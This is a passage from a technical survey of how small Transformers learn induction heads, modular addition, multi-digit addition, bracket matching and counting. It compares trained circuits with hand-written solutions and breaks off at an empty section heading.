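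### How gradient descent finds the circuit

To see why training takes this route, Edelman and colleagues analyzed a simplified model with two trainable parts. A vector *v* sets how much the first layer takes from the token at each distance back. Each entry of a matrix *W* sets how strongly the second layer attends for one pairing of current token and stored token. Both start at zero, so at first each position stores an even average of the tokens so far, and the second layer doesn't use that average.

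1. On the first step of gradient descent, *v* doesn't move. *W* multiplies everything the first layer stores, and *W* is zero, so changing *v* couldn't affect the output. *W* does move, and its diagonal moves most. In a sequence with many "a"s, the current token is probably "a" and so is much of the stored average, which strengthens the link from "a" to "a". *W* becomes a mixture of the identity matrix, which matches equal tokens, and a flat matrix, which amounts to counting single tokens.

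2. On the second step, what the first layer stores does matter. Looking back exactly one place gives the highest scores to tokens that really did follow the current token, so the entry of *v* for that distance grows fastest. The output is now a weighted sum of token counts and pair counts.

The second layer therefore learns to match before the first layer gives it anything precise to match against, whereas a programmer would write the first layer's operation first. Edelman and colleagues saw signs that the second layer also learns first in real Transformers, though less clearly. The proof covers only two training steps, with step sizes chosen to make the result hold, and the second step has to be much larger than the first.

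Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, kept the softmax and asked what pushes a model off the plateau in the right direction. In their reduced model, two numbers do nearly all the work: δ, the first layer's preference for the previous position, and β, the strength of the second layer's match. Near the plateau, where both are about zero, the loss is approximately

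L = L_plateau − c_β β − c_δ δ

A rough calculation makes both coefficients zero and leaves only a term in the product βδ. That term would lower the loss just as well if both numbers became negative, which would not produce an induction head. A more careful calculation finds that both coefficients are slightly positive. Averaged over random chains, the token just before the current one is slightly more likely than usual to come next, which favours looking back one place. And where a token often follows the current one, the text before it contains slightly more copies of the current token, which favours matching. For sequences of length *N*, the resulting rates are

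dβ/dt ≈ I H_N / 3N

dδ/dt ≈ F / 3N

H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*, which grows like log *N*. *I* and *F* depend on the chains, and *F* is only about 0.08 with ten tokens. Matching again develops faster. Once both numbers are near 1, the softmax magnifies their effect and the loss falls steeply.

Gibson and colleagues tested this by randomly replacing the second-to-last token of each sequence, which removes the first tendency and leaves the second mostly intact. As predicted, β still grew in proportion to time, while δ grew with the square of time because its growth now depended on β. The predicted formation time, proportional to *N*/log *N*, also held in a two-layer Transformer that learned to predict only the last token. This prediction does not fully hold for more sophisticated optimizers and position encodings.

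Small starting weights can lengthen the plateau further. The match strength is a product of query and key weights, so it grows at a rate proportional to its current size. Wang and colleagues prove that this slows learning in a model that must both copy the token two places back and perform induction. The fixed-distance copy depends only on position and is mostly learned early. Learning of induction then stalls for a time proportional to the sequence length and to the logarithm of 1/σ, where σ is the size of the starting weights. Their proof assumes that the first layer is trained to completion before the second, so it doesn't show which layer would be learned first.

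### When training memorizes instead

As *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, Edelman and colleagues assumed unlimited data. With a new chain for every sequence, there is nothing to memorize. Gibson and colleagues instead drew all their training sequences from a fixed set of chains over ten tokens. A model could then store the chains in its weights and use the sequence only to recognize which one it was reading. What their two-layer models did depended on the size of the set:

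| Chains in the training set | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer than about 94 | Memorizes the chains and never forms an induction head |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Forms an induction head, then gradually switches to memorization |
| More than about 7,000 | Forms an induction head and appears to keep it |

The upper threshold is an extrapolation, since a model near it would take extremely long to switch.

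In the memorizing circuit, as in induction, the first layer fetches the previous token. But the second layer attends broadly and averages over all the adjacent pairs, and a feed-forward layer combines this average with the current token to make the prediction. When Gibson and colleagues replaced the average from one chain's sequence with the average from another's, the model predicted according to the second chain. Because both circuits use a previous-token head, finding one is weak evidence that a model performs induction.

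The lower threshold depends on how quickly the model forms an induction head relative to how quickly it memorizes the chains. Of 64 runs at 94 chains that differed only in their random seed, some formed an induction head fairly early, and the rest had none after 50,000 steps. Slowing the learning of the previous-token preference, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the model the identity of each chain, which makes memorizing easier, raised it about tenfold. So the architecture and the data together don't determine which program a model will contain.

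Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, worked out how memorization holds induction back. In their task, common tokens have a usual partner that a model can memorize, while rare tokens don't. Memorization comes first because it takes only one change, a direct link from the current token to its partner. Once that link predicts a token correctly, the example has almost nothing left to teach the induction circuit. If *r* is the share of rare tokens and *s* is how often a common token has an unusual successor, the gradient that reaches the circuit shrinks to about

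r + (1 − r) s

of its former size. With both at 10%, that is 19%. Repetition has the opposite effect, and if the relevant pair appears *b* times in a long sequence, the gradient is about *b* times as large. Ordinary text has many rare words, variable successors and frequent repetition within a document, all of which favour induction.

The same paper gives qualified support to the view that training produces program-like weights. Musat and colleagues study a two-layer model with one head per layer and define 28 simple actions, such as "attend to the previous position" and "match the current token against what the first head stored". They prove that if the attention and output weights start as a combination of these actions, they remain one throughout gradient descent. Three of the actions make up the induction circuit and a fourth is memorization, and a model restricted to those four learned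 in nearly the same way as an unrestricted one. However, the theorem assumes that token embeddings are orthogonal and that each head writes to its own separate subspace, which is close to Tracr's layout, so it can't show that training would produce that encoding. The paper has experiments, but no proof, showing that models with other starting weights move towards these combinations.

In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) made memorizing impossible by using fresh random vectors as tokens. The last vector is correlated with a single earlier vector, and the model has to output the vector that followed that earlier one. They trained models with 2 to 32 layers and contexts of up to 1,024 vectors. Training failed in some settings, but every model that solved the task had strong previous-token and induction heads, which appeared as the loss dropped. The heads also transferred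 to handwritten characters. With the trained attention layers frozen and only new input and output embeddings to learn, a model reached 90% accuracy on the characters with at most a third of the computation needed to train from scratch.

Gonon and colleagues also studied how sharply the second head learns to attend. They fixed a perfect previous-token head and trained only the QK matrix. Under conditions that they checked on a representative run, they proved that the matrix settles into the direction that best separates the matching position from the others, while its size grows like the logarithm of training time. In some other runs, the direction was still noticeably off when training stopped. As the matrix grows, attention gets closer to RASP's all-or-nothing selector without reaching it. Tracr gets nearly all-or-nothing attention immediately by multiplying its attention scores by 100.

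Even when a model is sure to learn induction, which heads implement it can vary. A model with three layers of one head each has three pairs of heads that could form the circuit, and Musat and colleagues found that the starting weights determine which pair does. Large starting weights for one pair aren't always enough. The pair in layers 1 and 2 tended to form the circuit only if a weight belonging to the pair in layers 2 and 3 also started large, possibly because the pair in layers 2 and 3 hindered the one in layers 1 and 3. In deeper models trained to apply induction twice in a row, the circuits also included a few actions that the task doesn't require, which slightly improved accuracy by drawing attention away from irrelevant tokens.

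## Algorithms found in small Transformers trained on arithmetic, brackets and counting

A programmer asked to continue a repeated pattern would probably write something like induction, but trained Transformers solve some other simple tasks in ways few programmers would think of. Researchers have reverse-engineered small models that add numbers, check brackets or count letters, and found algorithms that a person can follow.

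Researchers chose arithmetic, bracket and counting tasks partly because they expected to find algorithms in the trained models. Redwood Research says it mostly studies tasks with a simple algorithmic solution, since these make a model's computation easier to reason about. Much of what a language model does has no known short program, so success on these tasks is weak evidence about the rest of its behavior.

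### Modular addition as rotation

Addition modulo P keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by P, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12, as on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer Transformer to add modulo 113. The model had four heads, 512 hidden units and no normalization. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

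The model places each number on a circle. For a whole number *k*, called the frequency, let *w* = 2π*k*/P. The number *a* becomes the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*). The angles then add according to the standard identities:

cos *w*(a + b) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin *w*(a + b) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

Each possible answer *c* gets the logit

cos *w*(a + b − c) = cos *w*(a + b) cos *wc* + sin *w*(a + b) sin *wc*

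For a given *c*, cos *wc* and sin *wc* are constants, so the output matrix can do this last step. The logit peaks when *c* equals a + b. Sums above P need no special treatment, because a full turn of the circle leaves the sine and cosine unchanged.

Take 3 + 4 modulo 5 with *k* = 1. Neighbouring numbers are 72° apart, so 3 is at (−0.81, −0.59) and 4 is at (0.31, −0.95). The identities give (−0.81, 0.59), which is the position of 2. With *k* = 2, the numbers are 144° apart and the logits differ:

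| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit from *k* = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Logit from *k* = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A single frequency would be enough to identify the right answer, but with *k* = 1 modulo 113, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998 against 1 for the right one. Adding several frequencies widens the gap, because only the right answer scores close to 1 at all of them. The trained model used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

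Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies with a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves. Only six frequencies had much weight in the embedding, and the later layers made significant use of five of them. The matrix from the hidden units to the logits was a sum of sine and cosine waves at those five frequencies, plus a remainder under 0.55% of its size. Along the ten corresponding directions, cos *w*(a + b) or sin *w*(a + b) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the hidden activations.

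Ablation supported this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. When Nanda and colleagues instead removed the ten directions from the hidden activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess.

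A programmer using Tracr would probably choose a method that doesn't need trigonometry. One option is a lookup table with a hidden unit for each of the 12,769 input pairs. Another is to store the inputs as ordinary numbers, have a head average them, and let a feed-forward layer look up the answer for each of the 225 possible sums.

The circle also took a long time to appear. The model soon memorized its training pairs, but its accuracy on new pairs stayed low until around 10,000 passes through the data, then rose to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement is called grokking. To see what happened in between, Nanda and colleagues tracked the loss when they kept only the five frequencies in the logits, and the training loss when they removed those five.

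| Passes through the data | What changed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 1,400 | The model memorized the training pairs without using the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | It came to rely on the five frequencies, while its ordinary training and test losses stayed flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, removed the memorized answers, and the test loss fell |

As with induction, much of the circuit existed before the sudden improvement. But these measures can't be used to predict when grokking will happen, because calculating them requires knowing which frequencies the finished model uses.

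### The clock and the pizza

The identities require the model to multiply cos *wa* by cos *wb*. Attention can multiply because weights that depend on one token scale the values from another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what happens without this ability by training two Transformers on addition modulo 59. One used ordinary attention, and the other gave every position the same fixed attention weight. Both models represented the numbers as points on circles, but the second seemed to add them differently.

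Zhong and colleagues call Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the clock and the new one the pizza. The pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two points, which gives their midpoint, somewhere inside the circle. Modulo 5, with *k* = 1, three pairs add up to 2:

| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 1 | 72° | 1 |
| 0 and 2 | 72° | 0.31 |
| 3 and 4 | 252° | 0.81 |

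All three midpoints lie on one line through the centre, at an angle of either 72° or 252°. Doubling either angle gives 144°, the position of 2 (252° doubled is 504°, or one full turn plus 144°). Each answer therefore has two opposite slices of the circle, like slices of a pizza.

A feed-forward layer can double an angle without multiplying. Two ReLU units give an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*. The resulting logit is

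|cos(*w*(a − b)/2)| cos *w*(a + b − c)

This is the clock's logit multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. When two points are opposite, their midpoint is the centre, so the logit is zero for every possible answer. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. Extra frequencies help here too. In the example modulo 5, the midpoint of 0 and 2 is 0.31 from the centre when *k* = 1 but 0.81 when *k* = 2.

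When Zhong and colleagues kept just one circle of the fixed-attention model's embedding, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The model also failed at particular distances between *a* and *b*, as the extra factor in the pizza formula predicts. The ordinary model's accuracy didn't depend on that distance.

To find out which settings led to which algorithm, they mixed learned and fixed attention in varying proportions:

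M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

M is the learned attention pattern and J is a matrix of ones. Models mostly learned the pizza algorithm at low α and the clock algorithm at high α, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider models needed a higher α to learn the clock algorithm, perhaps because widening a model helps its linear layers more than its attention. Some models seemed to mix the two algorithms.

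This comparison left out most of the models, because only 34% of the one-layer Transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers passed the test for circular embeddings. Some of the others had embeddings arranged along lines or three-dimensional curves. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those models added, so the two explained algorithms cover only a minority of the trained models.

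### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm, which it compares to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that a whole number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. In the networks, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to numbers that are close together on its circle, and several frequencies together single out one.

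McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of random frequencies needed to separate the right answer from the others by a good margin grows only logarithmically with the modulus. By their formula, four random frequencies modulo 113 have at least a 50% chance of putting the right answer ahead of every other by a tenth of the maximum logit. The number of frequencies that trained networks used also grew logarithmically.

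In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the signals entering the hidden units. In models with ordinary attention, which should have been clocks, they found the same disc of midpoints as in the pizza models, including in models that Zhong and colleagues had published. They then trained 703 models of each type and found that the hidden units responded most strongly when *a* and *b* were close together, whichever type of attention the models used. They concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

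Their proof that the clock can't occur assumes that each hidden unit receives a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, and measurements suggest that trained models fit this description well. But Zhong and colleagues found a difference in the outputs that a shared disc at the hidden layer doesn't by itself explain. McCracken and colleagues' claim is also about an abstract algorithm, which they say can have different implementations, just as the same graph search can use a list or a queue. In the terms of section 1, the dispute is partly about how much detail "same algorithm" should include. Not all researchers have adopted the new account, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard model as a clock.

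He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, show how hidden units that only add waves can produce the products that the clock requires. They studied a feed-forward network without attention. Suppose a hidden unit adds one wave in *a* and one in *b*, both shifted by a phase φ, then squares the result and sends it to the logits through a wave with phase 2φ. Its contribution to the logit for *c* is

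(cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ))² cos(*wc* + 2φ)

= cos²(*w*(a − b)/2) [cos *w*(a + b − c) + 2 cos(*wc* + 2φ) + cos(*w*(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

The first term in the square brackets is the clock's logit and doesn't depend on φ. The other two terms cancel when many units have evenly spread phases. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, using both frequencies, this leaves 0.75 for the correct answer, 2. It also leaves 0.125 each for 1 and 3 (the answers to 3 + 3 and 4 + 4) and −0.5 each for 0 and 4.

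The trained networks, which added modulo 23, matched this closely. Each of the 512 hidden units used one frequency, and its output phase was twice its input phase. Replacing the networks' ReLU with squaring after training left the accuracy at 100%. Replacing it with cubing reduced the accuracy to about 4%, because only the part of the function that has the same value at *x* and −*x* contributes to the answer, and cubing has no such part.

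The network spreads this job across hundreds of noisy units whose errors cancel, a design a programmer would be unlikely to choose. He et al. show that each unit's frequency depends on its random starting weights. Frequencies compete within a unit, and the one that wins usually starts strong, with its phases nearly aligned. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this analysis assumes waves are the right way to describe the weights, and tries to explain from the training data why waves appear.

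Whether a program is visible in a network can depend on how the numbers are represented. Researchers had reported that Transformers trained on modular multiplication used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) instead looks for waves in the numbers' discrete logarithms. Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms, so multiplication also becomes addition around a clock. Modulo 5, for example, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are successive powers of 2, so their logarithms are 0, 1, 2 and 3. To multiply 3 by 4, one adds their logarithms, 3 and 2, modulo 4 to get 1, the logarithm of the answer, 2.

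Modular addition can also be one step of a larger program. *Assign and Add* (2026) trained a two-layer Transformer to look up the values of variables and add them. A modified induction head fetched the values, and a feed-forward layer did the modular addition.

### Adding ordinary numbers from left to right

People usually add long numbers from right to left, carrying as they go. A Transformer that writes its answer from left to right must account for carries before it has written the digits they come from. Quirke and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, studied how a one-layer model with three heads does this for five-digit numbers.

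Their account treats each column separately and needs three facts about it: the last digit of the column's sum, whether the column produces a carry by itself, and whether it sums to exactly 9. A column that sums to 9 passes on any carry it receives. For 33357 + 82243 = 115600, this gives:

| | Ten thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 3 + 8 | 3 + 2 | 3 + 2 | 5 + 4 | 7 + 3 |
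| Last digit of the sum | 1 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Carries by itself | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Sums to 9 | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Digit in the answer | 1 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The model gets the 6 in the hundreds column by adding 1 to 5, because the tens sum to 9 and the units carry. One head handles the column itself, another the column to its right, and the third the column after that. The feed-forward layer combines their results. Quirke and Barez suggest that this layer has memorized all 60 combinations (ten digits, three states for the next column and two for the one after), but they didn't test this.

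The model applies slightly different versions of this method across the answer:

| Digits of the answer | Method |
| --- | --- |
| First two | Uses all three heads at the "=" sign and learns faster, by a method that Quirke and Barez didn't work out |
| Middle two | The full three-column rule |
| Last two | A shorter rule, since fewer columns lie to the right |

The training curves also differed by digit, with the units digit learned fastest, which suggests that the model computes the digits largely separately. Ablation showed that the model computes each digit just before writing it. Removing the head that adds the current column raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08.

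The best evidence for this account is a mistake it predicts. In 555 + 445, the units carry, and both the tens and the hundreds sum to 9, so the carry should travel three columns to make 1000. A rule that looks only two columns to the right misses the carry from the units and writes 0 in the thousands place. Quirke and Barez predicted that the model would do badly on such sums, and it did, even though they had added extra examples to the training data. A second model, trained with a different random seed and optimizer, used the same subtasks and had the same weakness.

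A programmer who noticed that bug would fix it, but the design is reasonable. Engineers who build fast adding circuits use the same two facts, whether a column generates a carry and whether it passes one on, to avoid waiting for carries from the right. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) compares two-layer models to a full adder, the standard electronic circuit for adding two binary digits and a carry.

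The bug isn't inevitable. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) trained 46 small models on data with many difficult cases, and 29 exceeded 99.99% accuracy on sums and differences of up to 13 digits. These models work from left to right and gradually determine which columns will receive a carry. The paper confirmed this by swapping activations in four worked examples. All the accurate models had the same basic circuit, but its steps ran in different heads and at different times.

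The original model is also easy to explain partly because of its design. Quirke and Barez could have used two, three or four heads, and they chose three because that gave the clearest attention patterns. One head seemed to do several jobs when there were only two, and two heads seemed to share a single job when there were four.

### Checking brackets

Redwood Research studied a three-layer Transformer with two heads per layer that decides whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. A programmer would typically keep a running count, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing bracket. The string is balanced if the count never falls below zero and ends at zero.

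According to Redwood's hypothesis, the model does much the same from right to left, but with proportions instead of counts. It computes the share of opening brackets among the last one, two, three and so on, up to the whole string. No share may exceed 1/2, and the share for the whole string must be exactly 1/2.

| String | Last 1 | Last 2 | Last 3 | All 4 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
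| `(())` | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Balanced |
| `())(` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Unbalanced, because 1 is more than 1/2 |
| `()))` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | Unbalanced, because the total isn't 1/2 |

Proportions suit a Transformer because attention heads compute averages. A RASP programmer would probably use them too, as the Tracr bracket program in section 3 does. The trained model separately checks that the string starts with an opening bracket. A programmer would leave this check out, since any string that starts with a closing bracket already fails another test.

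Redwood tested the hypothesis with the swapping method described in section 4:

| Account | Loss recovered |
| --- | --- |
| Two heads check the total, and a third checks the shares along the string | 88% |
| The first two heads also check the opening bracket | 93% |
| Those two heads get their information from one head in the first layer | 88% |
| The third head combines separate checks at each position | 77% |
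| The same, corrected for where the first-layer head really attends | 84% |
| The detailed accounts of all three heads together | 72% |

The high-level explanation is better supported than the details. But these percentages overstate how well both do, because 0% is set at the very high loss the model gets when its labels are shuffled. A model that gave every string the same 26% chance of being balanced, which is the true share in the data, would score about 87%, so the full explanation does worse than a constant guess. Redwood responds that the model stays very confident after the swaps, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss, and that reducing its confidence would probably lower the loss considerably.

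Comparing scores is more useful. Redwood replaced the first-layer head's output with its output on a random string and still recovered 84%, so specifying what this head computes accounted for only four of the 88 points. The first 88% score also did not reveal that the check on the opening bracket was missing. In a later comment on the method, a Redwood researcher regretted having been so confident about how to interpret these numbers.

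### Two ways to count

A small change in architecture can determine which counting algorithm a model learns. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained one-layer models to replace each letter in a sequence with the number of times it occurs, so that A B D D B B becomes 1 3 2 2 3 3. They identified two strategies. In relation-based counting, attention compares each letter with all the others, and a single hidden unit can extract the count. In inventory-based counting, attention mixes the letters, and the feed-forward layer needs a hidden unit for each letter of the alphabet to extract the relevant count.

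With enough dimensions to give every letter its own direction, the options are:

| Attention | Strategy available with one hidden unit | Strategy available with a unit per letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed mixing | None | Inventory |
| Compares letters, with softmax | None | Inventory |
| Compares letters, with softmax and a beginning token | Relation | Either |
| Compares letters, without softmax | Relation | Either |

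The attention in the second row can tell which letters match, but it loses the number of matches because softmax weights sum to one, so every letter in "B B B" gets the same average as in "B". Adding a beginning token fixes this, as it does for `selector_width` in section 2. The trained models' accuracy largely matched these predictions for an alphabet of 32 letters and sequences of length ten.

A programmer might write either strategy, one by comparing every pair and the other by keeping a table of totals. But the best relation-based model with two hidden units reversed part of the RASP program by attending more to letters that didn't match. If it ignored matching letters completely, the beginning token would receive 1/(11 − *w*) of the attention for a count of *w* in a sequence of ten, instead of RASP's 1/(*w* + 1). For a count of 3, that is 1/8 instead of 1/4. A feed-forward layer can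 recover the count from either value.

Where both strategies were possible, Behrens and colleagues couldn't tell which one the models had learned. The weights showed signs of both, so some models may combine them.

Counting also depends on the model's width. The simplest way to keep separate totals is to give each letter its own dimension, and *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) describes a solution that needs at least as many dimensions as tokens in the vocabulary. Trained models often needed fewer, because counts are whole numbers and rounding removes the small errors caused by overlapping directions. Behrens and colleagues built a model by hand that counts all 32 letters with four dimensions, but it needs extremely precise attention, and training never produced a solution that small.

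## Hand-written and trained solutions to the same task

Researchers have compared trained Transformers with working ones built by hand for brackets, addition and simple logic. Training usually doesn't arrive at the hand-written solution, but that solution is often only one of several good ones.

### Brackets of several types

Redwood's model in section 6 handled one type of bracket, for which counting is enough. With several types, each closing bracket must also match the last bracket still open, so "[()]" is valid but "([)]" isn't. The valid strings form a Dyck language. A programmer would check them with a stack, a list that changes only at its end. The program adds each opening bracket to the end and removes it when the matching closing bracket arrives. The last item on the stack determines which closing bracket may come next.

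Yao and colleagues showed in 2021 how two Transformer layers can match nested brackets if the nesting never exceeds a fixed depth. The first layer computes how deeply each bracket is nested. A head in the second layer attends to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Ebrahimi and colleagues had already reported such stack-like patterns in trained models. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether training usually produces these patterns.

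They began by working out which attention patterns could solve the task at all. They assumed a first layer whose output depends only on each bracket's type and depth, and left the second layer free. Suppose someone inserts extra matched pairs into a string that ends in a closing bracket. The pairs don't affect what may come next, but each one adds something to the sum that the second-layer head computes, and layer normalization then divides this sum by its length. Say the sum is (3, 0) when the last unmatched bracket is "(" and (0, 3) when it is "[", and each extra pair adds (1, 1). After 100 pairs, the normalized sums are about (0.72, 0.70) and (0.70, 0.72). With enough pairs the difference vanishes, and the model can no longer tell which bracket is open. To be right at every length, it needs each matched pair to add exactly zero:

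exp(s_open) v_open + exp(s_close) v_close = 0

Here *s* is a bracket's attention score and *v* is its value vector. The value vectors don't depend on which position is attending, so the gap between the two scores can't either. This is the balance condition:

(q₁ − q₂) W_QK (k_open − k_close)ᵀ = 0

The condition must hold for every matched pair of brackets, with first-layer outputs k_open and k_close, and for any two closing brackets, with first-layer outputs q₁ and q₂. Wen and colleagues prove that it is also sufficient if the first layer's outputs are suitably independent and the feed-forward network after the head is large enough.

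Nothing in the condition requires the head to single out the last unmatched bracket. Even uniform attention satisfies it, because every score is the same and the gap is always zero. For example, each opening bracket could add 1 to a dimension for its type and depth, and its partner could subtract 1:

| String so far | "(" at depth 1 | "(" at depth 2 | "[" at depth 2 | Closing bracket allowed next |
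| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `(` | 1 | 0 | 0 | `)` |
| `([` | 1 | 0 | 1 | `]` |
| `([]` | 1 | 0 | 0 | `)` |
| `([](` | 1 | 1 | 0 | `)` |

A feed-forward network can then look up the type at the greatest depth. The head really computes averages, so the model also needs a beginning token, as some of the counting models in section 6 did. Wen and colleagues trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, and these models exceeded 99% accuracy.

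The uniform version still stores the contents of a stack, as a sum, and a RASP programmer could easily have written it. A model may therefore be running a clean program even if it lacks the stack-like attention pattern.

Most trained models lacked the pattern. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and at most four levels of nesting. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but their attention varied with the learning rate, position encoding and random seed. Wen and colleagues measured this variation by summing the squared differences between two models' attention patterns on the same string. Over 40 seeds, the average was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without, not far below the 2.85 for completely random patterns. It fell to 0.24 when they fixed the first layer and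 gave every combination of bracket type and depth its own dimension, so much of the variation may come from what the first layer happens to learn.

High accuracy on short strings didn't carry over to long ones. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, models with a fixed first layer did worse the further their attention was from balanced. Wen and colleagues then penalized models during training for changing a prediction when a block of nested, matched brackets was added to the front of the string. This made the models' attention more balanced and improved their accuracy on long strings. But the penalty also directly trains a model to ignore irrelevant brackets, so the improvement may not come from balanced attention alone.

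The paper also proves that looking at a single weight matrix can't always reveal which model it belongs to. For any one weight matrix in a large enough Transformer with random weights, there are, with high probability, two ways to prune the network (set some of its weights to zero) so that the two pruned networks approximate different models but have exactly the same version of that matrix. Because these networks come from pruning, the theorem doesn't show that trained models are this ambiguous.

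Wen and colleagues limit their criticism to what they call myopic methods, which examine one component at a time. They don't claim that analyzing a whole model fails, or that readable attention patterns never emerge. The evidence for induction in section 4 isn't myopic, because it came from multiplying matrices from two layers and swapping activations between inputs. Section 10 covers attempts to recover complete programs from trained bracket models.

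### Ten-digit addition

AdderBoard is a contest to build the smallest Transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Its organizer, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, had asked two AI coding agents to train such a model, and they returned models with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. Entrants can set the weights by hand or train them with any method that isn't specific to addition. The model has to write its answer one digit at a time, and the code around it can't do any of the adding.

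In April 2026, the smallest hand-coded entry on the board had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62. Outside the board, *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a trained model with 57 parameters, and *TinyAdder* includes a hand-coded one with 9, though its author admits that it stretches the rules.

*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, a blog post by the author of a 36-parameter entry, explains how the hand-coded model works:

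1. A head gives each digit its place value. It attends to special tokens such as the plus sign, with a weight that falls tenfold for each position after them.
2. A second head adds up the digits times their place values. Digits of the answer that the model has already written count as negative, so the sum is the amount still to be written.
3. The model compares this amount with ten candidates, each a digit plus one half, times the current place value. The nearest candidate wins.

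For 27 + 15 with a three-digit answer, the last step looks like this:

| Digit to write | Amount left | Nearby candidates | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hundreds | 42 | 50 for 0, 150 for 1 | 0 |
| Tens | 42 | 35 for 3, 45 for 4 | 4 |
| Units | 2 | 1.5 for 1, 2.5 for 2 | 2 |

The units digit is a tie, so the model has to round up there. Because attention returns averages rather than sums, the model also divides the candidates by the number of positions.

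The model adds the two numbers as single quantities, so it never computes a carry. This requires a single activation to hold an 11-digit number. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers are accurate to only about seven digits, so the model uses 64-bit ones. Its author doubts that gradient descent could find this solution, because the very large logits would probably make training unstable and almost nobody trains with 64-bit numbers.

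Zarechnev's trained model works column by column. It has one layer, one head and a five-dimensional residual stream, and it reads and writes numbers with the units digit first. Two dimensions encode the digit and three encode its position. The head's attention depends only on position, and the head copies information about the digits it attends to. Two hidden units in the feed-forward layer then detect carries. With one hidden unit, the model got only 60% of digits right.

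How the model tracks a carry across several columns is less clear. In describing the task, Zarechnev says the model looks ahead at the input digits, but he later writes that the 57-parameter version instead passes carries along through the digits it has already written. That would be simple if the model wrote the units digit first. If a column has input digits X and Y and answer digit Z, then X + Y − Z is 9 or 10 when the column produces a carry and −1 or 0 when it doesn't. On the project's code page, Zarechnev, who posts there as evindor, calls the work a weekend project rather than a real scientific paper.

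| | Hand-coded, 36 parameters | Trained, 57 parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First digit written | Most significant | Units |
| Encoding of a digit | A single number | A point on an arc of a circle |
| What attention collects | A running total of all the digits | Digits at particular positions |
| Carries | Never computed | Detected by two hidden units |
| Choice of answer digit | Nearest of ten candidates | Best match among the ten digit vectors |

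The two models share some general steps, such as using position to decide how to combine digits and comparing a result with ten candidates, but their central calculations differ. The smallest hand-coded entries, however, seem closer to the trained model. AdderBoard's short notes on the 10-parameter entry mention position-based rotations and a single number for the carry, which suggests that it also works by column. Whether hand-coding and training lead to the same addition algorithm therefore depends on which hand-coded model is compared.

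The trained model was also partly designed by hand. Zarechnev separated digits from positions and fixed the position encodings in advance. He also required the ten digits to lie on a circular arc. An earlier version allowed an ellipse, but it learned a shape within 0.5% of a circle. To save parameters, he used the same matrix for queries and keys, with only a rotation between them, as a hand-coded model had done. Quirke and Barez's addition model had far fewer such constraints.

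### What the parameter counts leave out

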